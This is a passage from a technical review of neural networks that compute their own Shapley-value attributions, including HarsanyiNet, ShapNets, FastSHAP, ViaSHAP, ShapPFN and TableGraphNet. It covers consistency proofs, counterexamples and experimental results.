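2. A unit computes a weighted sum of selected units in the layer below, called its children. Units in the first layer have features as children.
3. If any child is 0, the unit outputs 0. Otherwise it passes the sum through a rectified linear function.
4. The prediction is a weighted sum of the units in all layers.

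Training determines which children each unit has, along with the weights. Let $R_k$ be the set of features that reach unit $k$ through its children, their children and so on. If one of these features is absent, its zero passes up to unit $k$. If all are present, the unit has the same value $z_k$ as on the full input, because no other feature affects it. As a function of the coalition, the unit is therefore $z_k$ times the function that is 1 when a coalition contains all of $R_k$ and 0 otherwise, which is one of the basis functions in Young's proof. The members of $R_k$ are interchangeable and divide $z_k$ equally. With output weights $w_k$, adding up the shares gives

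$$\phi_i = \sum_{k:\; i \in R_k} \frac{w_k z_k}{|R_k|}.$$

Suppose a unit for features 1 and 2 adds 6 to the prediction and a unit for features 1, 2 and 3 adds 3. Features 1 and 2 then get 3 + 1 = 4 each, and feature 3 gets 1. This division adds almost no time to the forward pass.

The all-or-nothing rule in step 3 is hard to train, so *HarsanyiNet* replaces it with a smooth function of the children's values. The guarantee still holds because this function is exactly 0 when any child is 0. However, the function rises steeply. With the settings for tabular data, a feature 0.01 above its baseline switches on at least 76% of a first-layer unit's activity if the unit's other inputs are well above theirs. The attributions describe the effect of removing a feature completely, and a small change near the baseline can have almost the same effect.

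The table shows classification accuracy from the experiments in *HarsanyiNet*. It includes Wang and colleagues' Deep ShapNets, which stack several layers of Shapley modules. Census, Yeast and TV news are tabular datasets with 8 to 12 features. The last column gives the root mean squared difference between a Deep ShapNet's built-in attributions and the exact Shapley values, in units of the network's output.

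| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet | Attribution error of Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% | 0.127 |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% | 0.239 |

HarsanyiNet and the Shallow ShapNet had attribution errors below 0.000001 on every dataset, which is the level of rounding error. DeepSHAP estimates for the same HarsanyiNets on the tabular data were off by 0.70 to 1.31. The image tests computed exact values for only 12 sampled variables at a time.

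The image comparison with Deep ShapNets is less reliable. Its ShapNet accuracies come from the best of ten runs with the released code, but Wang and colleagues reported 99.50% on MNIST and 82.06% on CIFAR-10 for their own ShapNets. Against those figures, HarsanyiNet has no advantage on MNIST and a smaller one on CIFAR-10.

Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary network of similar size (205 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 107). On harder image tasks, the network sits on top of VGG-16, a pretrained image network. It classified 102 kinds of flower with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, it scored slightly higher than a specialized network (96.8% compared with 96.3%).

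Because of these earlier layers, the features that HarsanyiNet treats as present or absent in an image are positions in an intermediate layer, each of which combines information from several pixels. Its attributions are exact Shapley values for those positions, not for pixels. Networks with separately trained early layers also differ in what "absent" means, so a comparison between them is consistent only relative to each network's own value function.

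The number of units also limits how many interactions the network can represent. The version for tabular data has 300 units, while the 12 Census features have 4,095 non-empty subsets, each a possible interaction. *HarsanyiNet* offers evidence that a limited number of units is enough in practice, since most interactions were close to zero in several ordinary trained networks, including ResNet-32 and VGG-16. For MNIST, that test covered only eight randomly chosen regions per image.

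### Why stacking Shapley modules loses the guarantee

A Deep ShapNet lets many features interact without a module for every group. Its first layer computes Shapley values as before. The second layer takes these values as inputs, with a baseline of zero, and computes Shapley values of a new function of them. Further layers repeat this, and the prediction is the sum of the last layer's values. With 16 features, four layers of eight two-feature modules are enough for every feature to interact with every other. A Shallow ShapNet would need 120 two-feature modules to cover all pairs, and would still miss interactions among larger groups.

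Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting attributions satisfy local accuracy and missingness, but they do not claim consistency. Local accuracy holds by definition, since the prediction is the sum of the attributions. Missingness holds because a feature at its baseline gets 0 from the first layer, which puts it at the baseline of the second layer, where it gets 0 again, and so on to the last layer.

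The following counterexample, worked out here, shows that consistency fails. Take two features with baseline zero and let the first layer's function be $2x_1x_2$. Neither feature has any effect alone, so the module gives each of them half:

$$z_1 = x_1x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1x_2.$$

The second layer of network A takes only $z_1$ as input, and the second layer of network B takes only $z_2$. Both networks sum the outputs of their last layer to make a prediction.

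| | Network A | Network B | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for any input | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | |
| Attribution of $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two networks compute the same function, so all their marginal contributions agree. By marginality, a consistent rule must give them the same attributions, so at least one network's attributions break the axiom. If network B's second layer is $1.5z_2$ instead, the contribution of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is present rises from 1 in A to 1.5 in B, but its attribution still falls from 1 to 0. The example does not depend on exact multiplication, since the rectified linear unit $2\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has the same effect for inputs between 0 and 1.

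The proof for Shallow ShapNets fails here because removing a feature in the second layer has a different effect from removing it from the input. In the second layer, removing feature 2 sets $z_2$ to zero and leaves $z_1$ unchanged. Removing feature 2 from the input would also make $z_1$ zero, since $z_1$ is a share of an interaction with feature 2. The second layer of network A therefore attributes nothing to feature 2, although the prediction depends on it.

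### The prediction fixes the sum, not the division

Ordinary training compares only the prediction with the correct answer, and the prediction determines only the sum of the attributions. Adding any amount to one feature's attribution and subtracting it from another's leaves the prediction unchanged. Local accuracy therefore does not constrain how the sum is divided among features, and missingness constrains it only when a feature is at its baseline. This is also true of TableGraphNet.

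An additive model's output can be divided among the features in only one way, apart from constants, because each attribution can depend on only one feature. Shallow ShapNets and HarsanyiNets use a fixed formula for the division. If the network instead learns the division, some further constraint is needed to guarantee consistency.

Xiong and colleagues propose neural additive experts, an architecture that relaxes additivity. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and the feature's attribution is a weighted average of their outputs. The weights depend on all the features, which allows interactions. This lowers the housing error from 0.572 to 0.451 and the Year error from 85.25 to 78.66, close to the errors of the best unrestricted models.

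To show that the design can represent interactions, Xiong and colleagues construct a product of two features inside one feature's attribution. For $x_1x_2$ with $x_2$ between 0 and 1, feature 1 can have two experts with outputs $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$. At $(1,1)$ their weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so feature 1 gets $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ and feature 2 gets 0. Swapping the features' roles gives 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2. These are the same two attributions as in the Deep ShapNet example, so the attributions are not consistent in general. Xiong and colleagues also use a penalty that makes each feature's experts agree. As the penalty grows without limit, the model becomes purely additive, which restores the guarantee, but the model can no longer represent interactions.

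Other designs allow a different attribution to be computed exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) restricts graph neural networks to polynomials of limited degree. The gradient along the straight line from baseline to input is then also a polynomial, so evaluating it at a fixed number of points is enough to integrate it exactly. Earlier work by Hesse and colleagues computes the attribution exactly with a single forward and backward pass, for networks without constant terms whose output scales in proportion to the input, and with a baseline of zero.

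Such methods remove the numerical error from Integrated Gradients, but the inconsistency shown earlier remains, even in networks without constant terms. With rectified linear units, these networks can compute $\min(x_1, 2x_2)$ and $\min(2x_1, x_2)$. At $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, each function is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Along the straight line from the baseline to $(1,1)$, the first function equals $x_1$ and the second equals $x_2$. The exact Integrated Gradients attributions are therefore $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while the Shapley values are again 1/2 for each feature in both functions.

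### How far Deep ShapNets are from exact Shapley values

A counterexample does not tell us how large the errors are after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues measured them by comparing built-in attributions $\gamma$ with Shapley values $\phi$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i - \gamma_i|}{d \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i}.$$

The numerator is the total disagreement, and the denominator is the number of features times the amount to divide among them. For classifiers, the reported value is the average of this ratio over the classes, weighted by predicted probability. The table gives averages over 100 untrained networks, 20 trained on the synthetic regression task, and 50 trained on each of the Yeast and breast tumor datasets. The last two columns show how well DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP (with its default sample size) estimated the Shapley values of the Deep ShapNets.

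| Networks | Shallow ShapNet, built-in | Deep ShapNet, built-in | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $2.97 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.29 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.89 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.13 \times 10^{5}$ |
| Synthetic regression | $4.19 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.99 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3.71 | $3.05 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Yeast | $2.20 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0504 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Breast tumors | $1.20 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0167 | 0.120 | $4.09 \times 10^{-3}$ |

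The Shallow ShapNet's error is near numerical precision in three of the four rows. The breast tumor data have 30 features, too many to compute exact Shapley values, so the reference there was a KernelSHAP estimate from 65,536 samples. Error in that estimate may explain the larger difference of 0.00012.

Dividing by $d$ makes the errors for Deep ShapNets look small. Without that division, the total disagreement is about 8% of the amount to be distributed among the features for the synthetic task, 40% for Yeast and 50% for breast tumors. On all three tasks, the built-in attributions were more accurate than DeepSHAP's but less accurate than KernelSHAP's.

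The average error of $1.29 \times 10^{-6}$ for untrained networks is not good evidence of accuracy, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the average. If none of the errors in the 100 runs were negative, their standard deviation could be at most ten times the average, but it is 0.734. The negative errors likely come from the denominator, which can be negative when the Shapley values add up to a negative number. The denominator can also be close to zero, which would explain KernelSHAP's error of 213,000 in the same row. Two of the Shallow ShapNet averages, for synthetic regression and breast tumors, also have standard deviations too large for errors that are never negative. *HarsanyiNet* still supports the Shallow ShapNet's accuracy, because it also found errors at rounding level, using a measure in which errors cannot cancel.

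Speed is a better argument for Deep ShapNets. They compute attributions along with the prediction, and in a test with 16 features this took less than half as long as DeepSHAP on the same network and about 1/29 as long as KernelSHAP. However, DeepSHAP explained an ordinary network with the same number of parameters in less than half the time the Deep ShapNet needed.

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues removed the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how far the score for the predicted digit fell. They also removed pixels to turn one digit into another. Deep ShapNet attributions did better on both tests than five other methods, including DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, and came second at finding the least important pixels. These tests check whether attributions identify influential pixels in a single network, not how attributions change between networks.

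### Penalties on the attributions

Since a Deep ShapNet computes its attributions during training, the training loss can include them. Wang and colleagues tried two penalties on the attributions. The ℓ1 penalty is the sum of the absolute attributions and favors explanations with few non-zero values. The ℓ∞ penalty is the largest absolute attribution and favors spreading credit evenly across features.

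On the breast tumor data, the ℓ1 penalty raised the share of zero attributions from 21% to 84% and left accuracy at 96.0%. The ℓ∞ penalty raised the share to 43%, with 95.7% accuracy. On Yeast, the ℓ∞ penalty made the attributions more even, lowering their standard deviation from 1.05 to 0.77 times their average size, while the ℓ1 penalty raised it to 1.23 times. Accuracy on Yeast was 59.2% with either penalty and 58.7% without one.

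Networks with very different attributions can therefore be about equally accurate. Some of the difference may come from a change in the function the network computes. On MNIST, networks trained with a penalty often kept more of their score when Wang and colleagues removed pixels, so their functions had changed. But the counterexample shows that attributions can also shift while the function stays the same, and a penalty on attributions rewards such shifts. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

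None of these experiments tests consistency, which would require comparing pairs of networks that meet the axiom's condition. The measured distances don't establish consistency either. If every attribution were off by the Yeast average, about 5% of the amount to divide, then by the error bound given earlier, a feature's built-in attribution could fall even though its exact Shapley value had risen by almost 10% of that amount.

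## Networks trained to output their own Shapley values

A network can be trained to divide its prediction among the features by adding a loss term that is smallest when each feature's share equals its Shapley value. This avoids the fixed formulas that restrict HarsanyiNet and Shallow ShapNets, but the attributions are guaranteed to be exact, and therefore consistent, only if training reaches the lowest possible loss.

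### FastSHAP: one network explains another

The approach began with networks that explain other networks. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a second network, the explainer, to output the Shapley values of a finished model in a single pass. KernelSHAP repeats its linear fit to the coalition values for every input. FastSHAP does the fitting once, during training, by minimizing

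$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over the explainer's weights. Here $v_x(S)$ is the finished model's value for coalition $S$ at input $x$, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the explainer's attribution. Training needs no precomputed Shapley values.

If the attributions at an input must add up to $v_x(N) - v_x(\emptyset)$, the fit has a single best solution, the Shapley value. An explainer with the lowest possible loss therefore outputs exact Shapley values for almost every input from the data distribution. Jethani and colleagues note that this requires enough data, perfect optimization and a network flexible enough to represent the solution. The same conditions apply to *FastSHAP*'s successors. For example, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves exactness at the global optimum only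 for situations that the trained policy reaches.

On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of one pass of the explainer, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Jethani and colleagues also make the estimates add up to the correct total by spreading any gap evenly over the features, and prove that this never moves them further from the true values. On census data, applying this correction during training and afterwards cut the average error from 0.050 to 0.023.

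### The loss and the training loop

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, merge the explainer and the model. Their method, ViaSHAP, trains one network that outputs an attribution for each feature, and the sum of the attributions is the prediction:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x).$$

A classifier has one such set of attributions per class. The total loss is

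$$\text{prediction loss} \;+\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The second term, the Shapley loss, looks the same as FastSHAP's loss, but $v_x(S)$ is now the output of the network in training, with the absent features at their baseline values. The number $\beta$ sets how much this term counts. Training repeats four steps:

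1. Run the network on a training example, add up the attributions and compute the prediction loss.
2. Draw a random coalition, set the other features to their baseline values, and run the network on this masked input and on the baseline itself.
3. Subtract the baseline output from the masked output, and compare the result with the sum of the original attributions for the features in the coalition.
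4. Multiply the squared difference by $\beta$, add it to the prediction loss and update all the weights.

The probability of drawing a coalition is proportional to its KernelSHAP weight, which is highest for very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, about 30% of the draws have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, while only 3% have exactly ten present. Alkhatib and colleagues use $\beta = 10$ and 32 coalitions per example by default.

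The product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, for which two Deep ShapNets gave opposite attributions, shows how the Shapley loss settles the division. Suppose the network already outputs $x_1x_2$ for every input. Its attributions at $(1,1)$ must add up to 1, so they are $t$ and $1-t$ for some number $t$. Training draws the coalitions {1} and {2} equally often, and the masked output is 0 for both, so the Shapley loss is

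$$\tfrac12\bigl[t^2 + (1-t)^2\bigr].$$

The Shapley loss is 0.5 for the division $(1,0)$, 0.3125 for $(3/4, 1/4)$ and 0.25 for $(1/2,1/2)$, which is the minimum. The prediction loss is the same for all of them, so only the Shapley loss distinguishes the correct division from the others.

### What the lemmas guarantee

Alkhatib and colleagues prove three lemmas and a theorem:

- Local accuracy: for any weights, the attributions add up to the prediction.
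- Missingness: in a network that globally minimizes the Shapley loss, a feature that never changes the output for any coalition gets an attribution of zero. This covers features that the network ignores as well as features at their baseline.
- Consistency: the attributions of two networks satisfy the axiom if each network globally minimizes the Shapley loss, possibly for different prediction targets.
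- Exactness: the attributions of a global minimizer are the exact Shapley values of its own predictions.

Only local accuracy applies to every trained network. The consistency lemma does not cover a pair of networks unless both reach the global minimum.

The proofs also assume that the minimum of the Shapley loss is zero, but in the example above it is 0.25. Zero is possible only for additive networks. If the loss is zero, then for a coalition containing only feature $i$, the attribution $\phi_i(x)$ equals the output with only that feature present minus the baseline output. This difference depends on $x_i$ alone, and the prediction is the sum of these terms. The published proofs therefore establish consistency only for additive networks, which are the easy case. The exactness proof also relies on uniqueness without symmetry, which van Batenburg refuted, although the proof's conclusion is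 still true for additive networks.

The guarantee extends to networks with interactions by an argument worked out for this report. Suppose a network minimizes the total loss and outputs zero at the baseline. Changing how it divides the prediction at one input among the features, while keeping the sum the same, changes no prediction, so no coalition value changes either. The division must therefore minimize the Shapley loss for those fixed coalition values, and by Jethani and colleagues' result, the division that does so is the Shapley value. Any two such networks with the same baseline then satisfy the consistency axiom, whatever interactions they contain.

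This argument requires that the network can change its attributions at one input without affecting those at others, and that its output at the baseline is zero. ViaSHAP's loss encourages a zero baseline output but does not enforce it. If the baseline output is $c$ instead, the best attributions differ from the exact Shapley values by $c/d$ for each feature. A designer could avoid this by subtracting the network's attributions at the baseline from its attributions at every input, and adding a constant to the prediction.

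### Why gradient training does not certify the result

Gradient descent may not find the lowest loss for a neural network, and a user cannot tell from the final loss whether it did, because the minimum depends on the function that the network has learned. For example, the network $x_1x_2$ has a Shapley loss of 0.25 at $(1,1)$ when it outputs its exact Shapley values, $(1/2,1/2)$. A network that computes $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has the same exact Shapley values at that input, but its loss is also 0.25 if it outputs the attributions $(1,0)$, because the masked output for each single-feature coalition is 1/2 and the attributions miss it by 1/2 in both cases.

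Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove a bound that makes this precise for FastSHAP's loss. If the attributions have the correct sum, their average distance from the exact values is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss reached and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. For an image divided into 196 patches, a gap of 0.0001 between the two losses allows an average distance of 0.034. But anyone who could compute $\mathcal{L}^*$ exactly would generally have the Shapley values already. The bound justifies lowering the loss, and does not turn a low loss into a certificate.

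Alkhatib and colleagues give bounds for networks with an imperfect loss. If the Shapley loss is $\varepsilon^2$, they conclude that the attribution of a feature with no influence has magnitude at most $2\varepsilon$. This assumes that the error on every coalition is at most $\varepsilon$, but the loss is an average, so the error on a rare coalition can be much larger. With 20 features, training draws any particular coalition of ten with probability about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the error on that coalition could be more than 2,000 times $\varepsilon$.

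A network's built-in attributions would have to be certified after training, for example by checking whether they fall within the intervals that Boetius and colleagues compute. An attribution outside its interval is wrong. This check works only for small networks, and one input at a time.

### Does the loss push the predictor toward additive functions?

In FastSHAP the model being explained is fixed, so the lowest possible Shapley loss is a constant. In ViaSHAP the network can also lower the loss by changing its predictions. Since the loss reaches zero only for additive functions, it penalizes interactions. Alkhatib and colleagues do not discuss this effect, and the following calculation is original.

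Let the four inputs $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ occur equally often, let the target be $x_1x_2$, and measure prediction error by its square. Assume that the network can represent any function and outputs zero at $(0,0)$. By symmetry, it has the same output $a$ at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If its output at $(1,1)$ is $p$, minimizing the total loss means minimizing

$$2a^2 + (1-p)^2 + \beta\,\bigl(a - \tfrac{p}{2}\bigr)^2,$$

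which gives $p = (4+2\beta)/(4+3\beta)$ and $a = \beta/(4+3\beta)$.

| $\beta$ | Output at (1,1), target 1 | Output at (1,0) and (0,1), target 0 | Attribution of each feature at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| very large | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For any positive $\beta$, the attributions are the exact Shapley values of the function the network computes. But as $\beta$ grows, that function moves away from the target and towards the best additive fit, so the attributions explain a less accurate prediction.

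The distortion does not always lower common accuracy measures. Every network in the table still ranks $(1,1)$ first, so its AUC is 1. If the target is instead 1 only when exactly one of the features is 1, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.5 at $\beta = 10$, because the same calculation gives an output of 0.59 at $(1,1)$, where the target is 0, and 0.41 at $(1,0)$, where it is 1. The same $\beta$ would have a weaker or stronger effect with other prediction losses, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size in real networks.

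Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023), in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, had warned that adding a penalty of this kind can pull training in conflicting directions. Their network, SASANet, has two modules. The first receives the features one at a time in random order and learns to predict the label from those seen so far. The second learns the average change that each feature causes in the first module's output, and the network's prediction is the sum of the second module's outputs. No term in the loss requires one set of attributions to match every masked output. The attributions are again guaranteed to be exact only if training reaches the optimum, and they can be less accurate for inputs unlike the training data.

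SASANet is evidence that self-explaining networks can model interactions between features. On a particle physics task, it reached an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.877 for an ordinary network and 0.775 for an additive one. It also predates ViaSHAP, which was presented as the first method to form predictions from Shapley values.

### Results on 25 tabular datasets and CIFAR-10

Alkhatib and colleagues trained four versions of ViaSHAP on 25 public classification datasets with 5 to 220 features. Two are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a one-dimensional function for each connection instead of a single weight. These two differ in how they represent the functions. The other two are ordinary networks with two hidden layers, a small one and one with as many parameters as the first KAN.

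The KAN versions predicted about as well as boosted trees and random forests, with no statistically significant difference in AUC. The ordinary networks did significantly worse than the first KAN. On the Jannis dataset, for example, the small ordinary network had an AUC of 0.57, against 0.86 for the KAN. Both types of network trained with the same Shapley loss, so the result suggests that the architecture, and not only the loss, can cause a poor fit.

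To test whether the Shapley loss lowers accuracy, Alkhatib and colleagues trained the KAN without it. The version with the loss had a higher AUC on 15 datasets, a lower one on 6 and the same on 4. Most differences were below 0.01, but on PC2, a dataset about software defects, the loss raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.83. The loss could still push the network towards additive functions, because additive networks do well on many tabular classification tasks. Penalizing interactions could even help by preventing overfitting.

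The reference for the attributions was KernelSHAP, run on each trained network until its estimates stopped changing. Alkhatib and colleagues used three measures of agreement:

- cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of attributions;
- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the features;
- $R^2$, which also compares the sizes of the attributions and can be negative when the fit is very poor.

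All three equal 1 for perfect agreement. With default settings, the first KAN had a median cosine similarity of 0.89 and a median rank correlation of 0.75 across the 25 datasets. Its cosine similarity on individual datasets ranged from 0.47 to 0.97.

Cosine similarity and rank correlation measure how close a network's attributions are to its Shapley values, but high agreement does not ensure consistency between two networks. Suppose the exact values for three features are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the network outputs 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The cosine similarity is 0.995 and the rank correlation is 1, but the first feature is off by 0.05, which can reverse the direction of a smaller real change between two networks.

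Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP with FastSHAP by training FastSHAP explainers on ViaSHAP's own networks. ViaSHAP's built-in attributions had a higher $R^2$ on 21 of the 25 datasets, and FastSHAP did better on the other four. The gap was sometimes large, as on the Satellite dataset (0.87 for ViaSHAP and 0.13 for FastSHAP). This setup gives ViaSHAP an advantage because its networks had already been trained to agree with their own attributions, so the results do not show which method would give better attributions for an ordinary classifier.

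The gain in speed is clearer. For 1,000 predictions on the census income data, KernelSHAP took 57 seconds and ViaSHAP took 0.003 seconds. On the dataset with 220 features, KernelSHAP took 12 hours and ViaSHAP took 0.002 seconds.

Alkhatib and colleagues also trained three image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with four masked versions of each image. A U-Net, a network designed for outlining objects in images, reached an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.968 for ResNet-18 and 0.960 for ResNet-50. Shapley values for images took too much computation, so they tested the networks' attributions by removing the half of each image that scored highest and measuring how often the network still classified the image correctly.

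| Network | Accuracy without the top half, ViaSHAP | Accuracy without the top half, FastSHAP | Accuracy with only the top half, ViaSHAP | Accuracy with only the top half, FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.611 | 0.755 | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.554 | 0.778 | 0.997 | 0.978 |

Better attributions score lower in the first two columns and higher in the last two, and ViaSHAP did better in all six comparisons. The test shows that its attributions identify influential regions, but attributions can do that without being close to the Shapley values.

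### Which settings changed the attributions

As Alkhatib and colleagues increased the weight $\beta$, the attributions moved closer to the Shapley values, while AUC hardly changed. Training took longer to converge, and above a weight of about 200 the networks no longer learned properly. The closer agreement may come partly from the networks becoming more additive, and therefore easier to explain. Alkhatib and colleagues did not measure how strongly the features interact in the trained networks, so their experiments do not separate this effect from better attributions for the same function.

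The number of coalitions mattered much less. Alkhatib and colleagues tried powers of two from 1 to 128 per training example and found that even one was enough for effective training. On the census income data, training with 32 coalitions took about four times as long as training without the Shapley loss. For FastSHAP, however, Jethani and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved when they drew more coalitions, and when they drew them in pairs in which each contains the features the other lacks.

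A link function converts the sum of the attributions into a probability. Removing it brought the attributions much closer to the reference values:

| Measure (KAN version) | With link function | Without link function |
|---|---|---|
| Median cosine similarity, 25 datasets | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Median rank correlation, 25 datasets | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Cosine similarity, MC1 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity, Indian Pines | 0.80 | 0.68 |
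| AUC, MC1 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| AUC, PC2 | 0.827 | 0.659 |

Without the link, the median $R^2$ was 0.93, but it was 0.33 on Indian Pines, which has 220 features and eight classes. The link's effect on prediction is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. AUC was lower without the link on 14 datasets and higher on 9. Alkhatib and colleagues report rejecting the hypothesis of no difference, but then conclude that the link has no significant influence.

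The efficiency constraint, which fixes the sum of the attributions, made no significant difference. The median $R^2$ was 0.93 with it and 0.96 without it. Adding a learned constant to the prediction, so that the network need not output zero at the baseline, also made no significant difference.

By default, ViaSHAP replaces absent features with their averages. Alkhatib and colleagues also tested the marginal value function on 14 datasets, filling in absent features from 128 random examples. AUC fell on 13 of the datasets, and the attributions had a negative $R^2$ on 11. A constant offset may be one cause, because ViaSHAP's attributions add up to the whole prediction, while marginal Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Spreading the difference evenly over the features would keep their order but worsen the cosine similarity and $R^2$. On the Abalone data, the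 rank correlation was still 0.70, although the cosine similarity was 0.10 and $R^2$ was −14.

### ShapPFN: the same loss in a tabular foundation model

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, made the marginal version work in a different kind of network. Their model, ShapPFN, trains on 256,000 synthetic datasets, then takes a new table of labeled rows as input and predicts the labels of further rows without more training. It adds a separate base term to the sum of the attributions, so the attributions do not have to account for the average output.

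Sena and Azevedo compared the same architecture with and without the Shapley loss. On 14 datasets with few features, the average $R^2$ against KernelSHAP was 0.963 with the loss and 0.179 without it, and the cosine similarity was 0.987 compared with 0.750. In both versions, the attributions and the base term add up exactly to the model's output. The comparison is the most direct evidence that local accuracy does not determine how the output is divided among the features, and that the loss brings the attributions close to the Shapley values. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

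On a larger benchmark, average AUC was 0.848 with the loss and 0.837 without it, and a similar model without built-in attributions also scored 0.848. A moderate weight on the loss therefore cost nothing. Higher weights did, in tests on validation data:

| Weight on the Shapley loss | Cosine similarity to KernelSHAP | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 0.979 | 0.798 |
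| 50 | 0.890 | 0.777 |

As the loss weight rose from 1 to 10, AUC fell by 0.031 while agreement with KernelSHAP stayed the same. A penalty on interactions would produce this pattern, but a heavily weighted second loss can also make training harder. ViaSHAP's AUC held steady over a much wider range of weights, so how much the loss lowers AUC seems to depend on the network and on how much the task relies on interactions.

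## Direct tests of consistency in trained networks

Agreement with KernelSHAP is only indirect evidence of consistency. A direct test is to find features that contribute more to one model than to another and check that their attributions are not lower in the first model. Terejanu and colleagues ran such a test on TableGraphNet because they had no proof that its built-in attributions are consistent.

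### How TableGraphNet divides a prediction

Terejanu and colleagues took their design from chemistry, where some models predict a molecule's energy by adding up a contribution from each atom. In TableGraphNet, the features in one row of a table play the part of the atoms:

1. A small neural network takes the values of two features, $x_k$ and $x_l$, and codes that identify them. It outputs a number $e_{kl}$, which Terejanu and colleagues call a distance. It does this for every ordered pair, including each feature with itself. Training sets the network's weights, and nothing forces $e_{kl}$ to equal $e_{lk}$.
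2. Each feature gets a summary, usually its outflow, which is the sum of the distances from it to all features, $a_k = \sum_l e_{kl}$. Several distance networks run in parallel, and each adds a summary.
3. A contribution network, the same for every feature, turns the summaries of feature $k$ into its attribution $\rho_k$.
4. The prediction is $\rho_0 + \sum_k \rho_k$, where $\rho_0$ is a learned constant.

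Local accuracy follows from step 4. Missingness holds because the distance and contribution networks have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's weighted sum), so they output zero when their inputs are zero. If feature $k$ is missing, the inputs for every pair that starts at $k$ become zero. The outflow of $k$ is then zero, and so is its attribution.

This would fail for the inflow, the sum of the distances from all features to $k$, because those pairs start at features that are present, so their distances need not be zero. Terejanu and colleagues nevertheless used both sums in their regression experiments. TableGraphNet did at least as well as an ordinary network on nine of their eleven datasets, but eight of the datasets were regression tasks, so most of this evidence comes from a version that does not guarantee missingness.

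The learned distances do not necessarily show which features interact. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning* tests networks of this general kind on synthetic data with known interactions, and reports that their learned connections match the true interactions at close to chance level.

An example calculated here shows that consistency cannot be proved for this architecture. Take two features with values between 0 and 1. With rectified linear units, a distance network can output $\min(x_1,x_2)$ for the pair $(1,2)$ and zero for the other three pairs. The prediction is then $\min(x_1,x_2)$, and feature 1 gets all of it. A second network can do the same for the pair $(2,1)$, so feature 2 gets all of the prediction. The two networks compute the same function, with or without missing features, so a consistent rule would give them the same attributions. However,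 at $(1,1)$ the attributions are $(1,0)$ for the first network and $(0,1)$ for the second.

### The test on handwritten digits

The example leaves open how often trained networks break the axiom. Terejanu and colleagues tested this on small images of handwritten digits, with 8 × 8 = 64 pixels as features, and held out 30% of the images for testing. Their two models $f$ and $f'$ were the scores that one network gives to two digits, such as 5 and 9, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. For an image $x$ and a pixel $k$, they checked this condition:

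$$\text{if } f'(z) - f'(z\setminus k) \ge f(z) - f(z \setminus k) \text{ for all } z, \text{ then } \rho'_k(x) \ge \rho_k(x).$$

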